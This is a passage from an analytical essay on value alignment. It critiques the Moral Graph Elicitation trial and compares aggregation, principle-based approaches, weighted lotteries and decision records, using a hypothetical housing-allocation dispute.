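Every card receives the same basic amount, *b*. "Joining order" gets nothing more. "Kept promises" gets *b* + 0.85*b* = 1.85*b*, and "Promises and rescue" gets *b* + 0.85 × 1.85*b* ≈ 2.57*b*. The scores add up to 1, so *b* is about 0.18.

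"Kept promises" has three times as many votes, but "Promises and rescue" ranks higher because it receives most of the other card's score. Nobody compared "Promises and rescue" with "Joining order" directly. The ranking assumes that if one card is wiser than another, and that card is wiser than a third, the first is also wiser than the third. Klingefjord and colleagues say that this assumption needs more research. If voters preferred "Joining order" to "Promises and rescue", the three cards would form a cycle and score 0.33 each. The trial produced one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its edges.

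The result also depends on which stories the model writes. If it had not written one about moving from "Kept promises" to "Promises and rescue", "Kept promises" would have scored highest, at 0.48, and the other two would have scored 0.26 each.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. They typically took about 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 edges. With three stories each, the participants cast at most 1,500 votes, or 15 per edge on average. If 10 out of 15 voters call a move a gain in wisdom, the share of Americans who would agree could range from about 42% to 85%, so many individual edges may be unreliable.

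In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The other headline figure, that 89% found the graph fair, is less clear because it is reported in three different ways. In the main text, participants saw their own card next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought their card's position was fair. In an appendix, 89% is the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, which is a much stronger result. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% agreed that both the process and its output were fair. The first version is the safest because it describes what participants saw, though it covers only three cards and not the whole graph.

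The researchers also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, using an approach called Collective Constitutional AI, in which participants submit short statements about how a chatbot should behave and vote on one another's. MGE scored higher on every question about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant. But the two methods differ in several ways, and people may have rated MGE higher because they enjoyed a conversation about themselves more than voting on a list.

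In 60 of the interviews about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. These interviews produced 20 values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them (about 13 interviews). As the researchers added more votes to the graph, this value rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance.

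One card in one scenario is weak evidence for that conclusion. Nearly four in five of the 60 interviews led to a different card, and the analysis doesn't show whether those cards rose too. People with similar experience can also draw opposite lessons from it. One participant had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She now considered abortion murder, and her card lost to another.

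The trial did not train a model on the graph, so it can't show whether anyone would prefer the resulting chatbot. Its participants came from one country and were not trying to manipulate the result. Klingefjord and colleagues also note that they asked what participants themselves would consider when answering, but the right values for a chatbot may differ from those for a human, for example in therapy.

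### Whose words are on the card

The paper includes the full interview with the woman who considered abortion murder. She told the model that she thought about how others would feel, remembered being scared, and turned to the Bible for guidance. According to her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs and should attend to feelings of "loyalty and blessing". She had not used either word, so they came from the model or from an earlier participant's card. Her card also left out her concern for other people's feelings.

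She approved the card on condition that it applied only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The model replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the project's stated goal was a single model for everyone. When she objected again, the model offered another reassurance. Her last words on the card were "Yes but only with fellow Christians", after which the model thanked her for submitting it.

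Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because it moved from a religious slogan to what the woman paid attention to. They also found no correlation between how ideological participants' first messages were and how well participants felt the final values expressed what they cared about. But the woman had stated a limit twice, and the card omitted it. A human interviewer could make the same mistake, but one model conducted every interview, so a tendency to soften people's demands could affect all 500.

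The design encourages this, because the model has to find a value behind every rule. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges in a footnote to its report that there isn't always one, and that the chatbot then "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". A value map would then replace the person's claim with something they hadn't asked for. Rosa wanted the old rules in writing, and an engineer wouldn't learn that from a card about promises.

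### What "wiser" assumes

Participants vote on which value is wiser, so the researchers don't have to impose an answer. But the definition of "wiser" assumes that people learn morally by discovering what really mattered about an earlier value, or by balancing it with others. Someone who believes that God's command is binding whatever its purpose may not accept that there is a deeper value to discover. In the trial, the winning card in the part of the graph about religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a user's own conscience and relationship with their faith. A believer could see the move from "Religious Adherence" to this card as a loss.

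Edelman and colleagues answer this kind of worry by comparing such a framework to a grammar, which determines how people can express values but not which ones they hold. That is partly right, since the cards in the trial range from discipline to curiosity and religious faith. But a format can still favour some values over others. A card about considering several perspectives is easier to write than one about obeying without weighing the options.

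The stories may have had more influence than the definition. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have voted "yes" because the story was well written. GPT-4 could just as easily have written about someone who followed every new interest, finished nothing and then discovered discipline. Showing half the voters that version would show how much the story affected their votes. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people, and suggest using participants' own experiences instead.

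### Conflicts that remain

Klingefjord and colleagues give several reasons why their graph contains so little conflict. Some disagreements are between slogans, and others disappear once it is clear that the two values belong to different contexts. Sometimes a third value balances the first two. If a conflict remains, the software leaves out the edge, which happened about 4% of the time. The rate was similar in the institute's earlier report, where 2 of 71 candidate edges were dropped because people disagreed about the direction.

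These figures probably understate the disagreement, because people voted only on pairs that the model had already picked as possible improvements on each other, which left out pairs of clearly unrelated values. A missing edge can therefore mean that people disagreed, that the values concern different things, or that nobody was asked to compare them. The housing office would need to record which. An edge can also hide an objection shared by everyone in a small group, such as wheelchair users.

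The choice of scenario also affects how much people agree. The institute reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for the chatbot's answer while still disagreeing about abortion. A chatbot can help someone think without taking sides, but the housing office has to decide who gets each flat. Rosa and the mother of the sick child might still want the same flat even if they agreed completely on how to tell an applicant that she must wait longer.

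Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some questions are about who wins and who loses, and that these may have no balancing value. They expect such questions to appear as cycles in the graph, and suggest using separate models for different groups or another method, such as voting. But a simple split between two groups would produce a missing edge rather than a cycle, so the office couldn't rely on cycles to find its hardest disputes. It would still have to test whether any design satisfies both claims.

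### Satisfaction and accuracy

People can be happy with a card that doesn't describe them very well. In one part of the trial, participants chose which cards would be wise to apply in their scenario. They picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. The similar rates could also mean that many cards are so general and agreeable that they suit almost any situation. The software had also selected cards similar to the participant's own, which made a good fit more likely.

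Participants also rated the process before it had affected them. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. For example, an applicant who feels well represented may feel differently later, when the chatbot uses her card to explain why someone else got the flat.

### What has followed

The institute's next step was to train a model. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data, train an open model on them and have crowdworkers evaluate it within four to six months. The closing report on the grant gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute has since released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model based on Meta's Llama 3.1. It was trained on computer-generated conversations about values, so even a good evaluation of it wouldn't show that a graph built from real people's votes makes a chatbot wiser.

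*Full-Stack Alignment* makes the moral graph part of a larger programme. Edelman and colleagues argue that information about values is lost as it passes through institutions. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a daily user count for a company and then quarterly revenue for investors. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that distinguish values from passing wants and preserve the reasons behind them. MGE is their case study, and the evidence for it is still the trial with 500 Americans.

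They suggest that AI representatives could one day use moral graphs to negotiate for the public when decisions must be made too quickly for a vote, such as when a company's AI system plans a project that would displace many people. But according to the 2024 paper, the method cannot resolve disputes like this one, which have winners and losers. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their open questions include whether MGE can work with larger and more diverse populations, and whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI agent in ways users would endorse.

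A separate study, *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), offers a better test of accuracy than asking people whether they feel represented. Participants played a role-playing game about privacy, and a language model inferred their values from the record. A few days later, the participants answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café for a 50% discount. The researchers compared these answers with the model's predictions. They also tested the same model without its anthropological instructions, to see whether the instructions helped.

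Ten questions are too few to judge a single person's profile, since guessing by coin toss would give at least eight right answers about 5% of the time. As with agreement between coders, the predictions also have to do better than guesswork, such as always choosing the most common answer.

The housing office could run a similar test before letting a language model interview applicants. It would give Rosa's card to someone who had never met her, ask that person to predict her judgment on new cases, and compare the predictions with her answers and with the most common answers among applicants. It could then repeat the test with a human interviewer's summary. Some cases should involve changing a rule for people already on the list, because Rosa's view differs there from a general liking for queues.

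## From a map of claims to a decision

Suppose the housing office has checked every entry in its map, and Rosa, Irena and the others agree that it describes them correctly. The office still has 100 homes to fill next year and can't meet all three demands: at least 40 homes each for people in danger, people who have waited longest and people with local ties.

The map can't settle this without a premise about what is right, for example that the office ought to do what most tenants want. That premise could be false even if every transcript is accurate. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and justice, treats people's preferences as relevant evidence for aligning AI but not as the final standard. There are several possible premises, and they would lead to different allocations of the 100 homes.

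### Following combined priorities

One argument is that the office should serve the people it affects, that those people know best what matters to them, and that it should therefore add up their priorities and follow the total. The office would have to decide whose priorities to add. Suppose 1,000 people each divide the 100 homes among the three groups, and their average answers are as follows:

| Who answers | Danger | Waiting time | Local ties |
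|---|---|---|---|
| 500 existing tenants | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 400 applicants long on the list | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| 100 applicants in unsafe homes | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 26 | 39 | 35 |
| Average of the 500 applicants | 32 | 58 | 10 |

People with local ties get 35 homes if the tenants take part and 10 if they don't. The tenants already have homes, but they will live next door to whoever moves in, and the answers don't show how much that should count. Either way, people in danger get fewer than 40 homes, mainly because there are so few of them.

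Averages also hide disagreement. If two people rate the importance of local ties at 5 and 1, the average is 3, the same as for two people who both answer 3. Giving local ties a moderate weight would suit the second pair but neither person in the first.

Rankings have a different problem. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the claims like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Danger | Waiting time | Local ties |
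| Group 2 | Waiting time | Local ties | Danger |
| Group 3 | Local ties | Danger | Waiting time |

Two of the three groups rank danger above waiting time, two rank waiting time above local ties, and two rank local ties above danger. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others. If the office holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

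### Methods for combining value systems

Researchers have long studied how to combine votes, but they have hardly begun to study how to combine value systems. In 2025, Abia Alonso and colleagues knew of only one published method, by Lera-Leri and colleagues, in which a number *p* determines how much influence outliers have. Methods for combining votes don't carry over directly, because people may understand the same value differently. The method by Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore needs data on how each person understands each value, which governments rarely have.

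Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend *p* = 1 when turnout is high and representative, and an infinite *p* for decisions that matter a great deal to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps. They call the second option "Rawlsian fairness", after the philosopher John Rawls, who was especially concerned with the worst-off. But an infinite *p* protects the person whose opinion is furthest from the rest, who may not be badly off.

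Suppose five people choose a weight for local ties, out of 100, and answer 10, 10, 10, 20 and 90. The 90 comes from a tenant who wants to keep newcomers out. With *p* = 1 the consensus is 10, and with *p* at infinity it is 50. A wheelchair user who answered 90 would shift the result just as much as he does. Abia Alonso and colleagues list values of *p* in between as carrying no risk of bias, but *p* = 2 gives 28, which is more than four of the five people wanted.

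They also propose two alternatives. One is to group people who understand the values in similar ways and produce a consensus for each group. This keeps the disagreement visible, but someone must still choose between the results. The other, which nobody had yet built, is to measure how far apart people are by the decisions their weights lead to. Two people who gave danger weights of 60 and 90 would count as close if the same 100 applicants would get homes under either weight.

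Aggregation is most convincing as a way to include people who don't take part. In 2023, 137,622 people, about 6.5% of Paris residents, voted on how to spend part of the city's budget. Studies have found that low turnout in such votes favours wealthier citizens. Abia Alonso and colleagues describe earlier work that combined participants' votes with an estimate of the whole society's values. On real data, the compromise satisfied both participants and non-participants well. But *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that when people reasonably disagree about a moral question, crowdsourcing the answer neither gives enough reason to believe it nor makes it politically legitimate.

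### Principles that opponents can accept

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach in 2020. He starts from the fact that people hold different but reasonable beliefs about value. Evidence and argument are unlikely to resolve these differences, so designers who built one moral doctrine into AI would be imposing it on everyone else. He concludes that they should look for fair principles that people can endorse for different reasons.

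He considers several ways to find such principles, including existing agreement on human rights, democratic votes and Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will have in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* adds that the public can evaluate principles more easily than a large set of data on individual choices.

In the housing case, people choosing behind the veil would not know whether they were Rosa, Irena or the mother of the sick child. Most would probably want the office to put serious danger first, as Rosa did once the child was in hospital. If so, people in danger get their 40 homes. That leaves 60 for the other two groups, who want 80 between them, and the veil is less help in dividing these. A cautious person might keep some homes for frail applicants who depend on relatives nearby, while someone who went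 by probability might favour the queue because more people are in it.

Agreed principles can also conflict. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* points out that lists of principles for AI don't show what to do when two of them contradict each other. Nearly everyone in the housing dispute could accept "help people in danger" and "keep your promises", and the office would still have to decide which to break. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers the worry about failing to agree less serious than it seems, and points out that people can agree on compensation for a harm. The office might help Rosa with her rent if a new rule delays her move, though that wouldn't get her back the job she turned down.

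### A justification for everyone affected

In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue that an AI system's operation must be justified to the people it affects, who may not share its designers' beliefs about value. They reject two popular standards, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved or takes the duty to justify seriously. They conclude that AI should follow principles that come out of fair processes.

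Even if the ranking software did exactly what the caseworkers intended and never misled anyone, Rosa could still ask why her place had changed, and "the caseworkers wanted it" would not be a sufficient answer. Requiring the software to be helpful also doesn't settle whom it should help when two applicants want the same home.

The office can't work out how to divide the 100 homes from this account alone. It would first need a fair way to decide, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests social deliberation that leads to principles people actively endorse. For the housing office, that might mean a panel with members from all three groups, the same information for everyone and a right to appeal. Two such panels could divide the homes differently, and presumably either split would be acceptable.

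People who lose may object that the process was unfair, and someone has to choose that process before there is an agreed way to choose it. The office isn't a neutral designer, because it has an interest in the result. A good process can also go wrong later. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes that a system can operate openly and perform almost perfectly, yet serve one group at the expense of others. He sees alignment as something institutions have to keep managing, and the people affected need a way to contest the institutions' decisions.

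### Claims in proportion to their strength

The philosopher John Broome gives "claim" a narrower meaning than it has in a value map. For him, a person has a claim to a good only if someone owes it to her. An applicant in a dangerous flat may well have a claim to a home in this sense, and so may Irena's mother, but Irena has only made a demand about a flat she won't live in. Before applying Broome's theory, the office would have to separate the claims in his sense from the other demands in its records.

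Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that people's claims should be satisfied, and that they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement is about fairness. Leaving a flat empty is perfectly fair to two people with equal claims, but it wastes the flat, so the office should usually accept some unfairness and fill it. Tossing a coin is second best, because only one person gets the flat but both had the same chance.

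If the claims are unequal, the lottery should be weighted. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, give a formula for each draw:

chance of person *i* = *c*ᵢ / Σ *c*ⱼ

where *c*ᵢ is the strength of that person's claim and the sum covers everyone still in the draw. Suppose one applicant is in danger, another has waited for years and a third has local ties, with claims of strength 3, 2 and 1. Their chances of getting a single flat are 50%, 33% and 17%.

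Jain and colleagues require that people with stronger claims have better chances and that everyone with a claim have some chance. A strict ranking breaks the second condition, because the person in place 101 has no chance, however close she is to place 100. But a lottery can meet both conditions without making chances proportional to claims. If there are two flats and the office draws twice, the three applicants' chances are 85%, 73% and 42%, whereas exactly proportional chances would be 100%, 67% and 33%.

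The office could give each group 33 of the 100 homes and draw lots for the last one. If 50 people are in danger and 400 have waited for years, a person in danger would then have about two chances in three of getting a home, and a long-waiting applicant about one in twelve. Because claims belong to individuals, this split would be proportional only if being in danger gave someone a claim about eight times as strong as waiting for years does.

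Software strengthens the case for lotteries. If three landlords bought the same ranking system, an applicant who just missed out with one could miss out with all of them. With three separate draws and a 30% chance in each, she would have only a 34% chance of missing out on all three. The system's estimates may also be wrong, and a strict ranking repeats the same mistake at every vacancy. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, combines Broome's theory with Gabriel's proposal and also calls for some randomness in AI decisions, partly because of the scale at which AI systems operate.

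Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that it is almost impossible to calculate the weights. It is unclear, for example, why damp should count 3 and nine years of waiting 2. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation depends on uncertain judgments. They are right, but a weighted lottery requires judging how much stronger one claim is than another, while a ranking requires only their order. In *Fairness as comparative desert*, Wu (2022) finds several problems in Broome's theory but still defends proportional satisfaction.

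A lottery could also leave a child under a collapsing ceiling while someone with a weaker claim is rehoused. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) argues that when you can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but you should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs fairness. By the same reasoning, the office could house people in serious danger first and hold a lottery among applicants whose claims are close.

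Rosa might still prefer a queue. If she had a 5% chance of a home each month, she would have a 29% chance of still waiting after two years, and she could never plan for a move-in date.

### Claims that rest on prejudice or false belief

Suppose a tenant tells the interviewer that newcomers bring crime and the office should keep them out of his building. If the interviewer leaves his claim out, she has made a political decision by herself, and the office won't know why some tenants oppose its plans. She may also miss a reasonable complaint, because if she had asked who would get hurt and how, he might have told her that the front door hasn't locked since spring.

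If the office counts his demand like any other, prejudice will affect who gets a home. It would be better to record the demand, give it no weight and state why. The public version of the map can paraphrase his words to spare the people they insult.

The positions differ in whether they can justify giving no weight to the tenant's wish for a building without newcomers. The veil of ignorance can, because someone behind it might turn out to be the newcomer. Broome's theory can too, because on that theory nobody owes the tenant such a building. But adding up priorities gives no reason to leave his out, so anyone who relies on aggregation needs a further principle. Gabriel offers one in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention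 to the worst-off.

False beliefs need different treatment, because people may change their demands once they accept the facts. The office can then weigh whatever they still want. A mistaken belief can also make someone ask for too little. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation. After years in a damp flat, an applicant might ask only for a heater. The office should record her request but also tell her what she qualifies for.

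A rule can disadvantage newcomers even if nobody behind it is prejudiced. Irena only wants help for her mother. But suppose 60% of applicants born in the city have relatives nearby, compared with 10% of recent arrivals. Extra weight for nearby relatives would help applicants born in the city six times as often. The office should check each rule's effects as well as people's motives. It could limit the extra weight to applicants who give or receive care, which would still cover Irena's mother.

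An elected housing committee, rather than interviewers and coders, should decide which claims get no weight, because voters can remove the committee and it can take legal advice. It should publish its rule for doing so before anyone reads the claims. Otherwise, the office could dismiss every objection to its software as ignorance. Anyone whose claim gets no weight should be able to see the reason and challenge it.

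### What the decision record should keep

*Accountability for reasonableness* is a framework for setting priorities in health care. *Fairness and legitimacy of decisions during delivery of malaria services*, a study from Zambia, lists its four conditions. Decisions must rest on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant, those reasons must be available to the public, there must be a way to challenge and revise decisions, and someone must enforce the other three conditions.

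Suppose the housing committee gives 40 homes to people in danger, 40 to those who have waited longest and 20 to people who depend on relatives nearby. Its record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims met | At least 40 homes for danger and at least 40 for waiting time |
| Claims overridden | 40 homes for local ties; Rosa's claim that new rules apply only to new people |
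| Reason given to people with local ties | The other homes go to people at risk of injury or who have relied on the queue for years |
| Reason given to Rosa | Some frail applicants would lose their relatives' help if they moved across the city; 40 homes still go by years waited |
| Claims given no weight | Keeping newcomers out, with the published rule that excludes it |
| What would reopen the matter | Fewer than 40 applicants in danger; enough overlap to meet all three demands; a successful appeal; the end of the year |
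| Who decided, and who hears appeals | The housing committee; the city's ombudsman |

Rosa can dispute the entry in the table. She could ask how many of the 20 applicants really depend on a relative's help, and if the answer is six, she has grounds for an appeal. If she were told only that most people disagreed with her, she wouldn't know why her reason counted for less.

The committee should set the conditions for reopening the decision before the first homes are allocated, with numbers and dates where it can, because once the results are in, it will be tempted to call any problem too small to matter.
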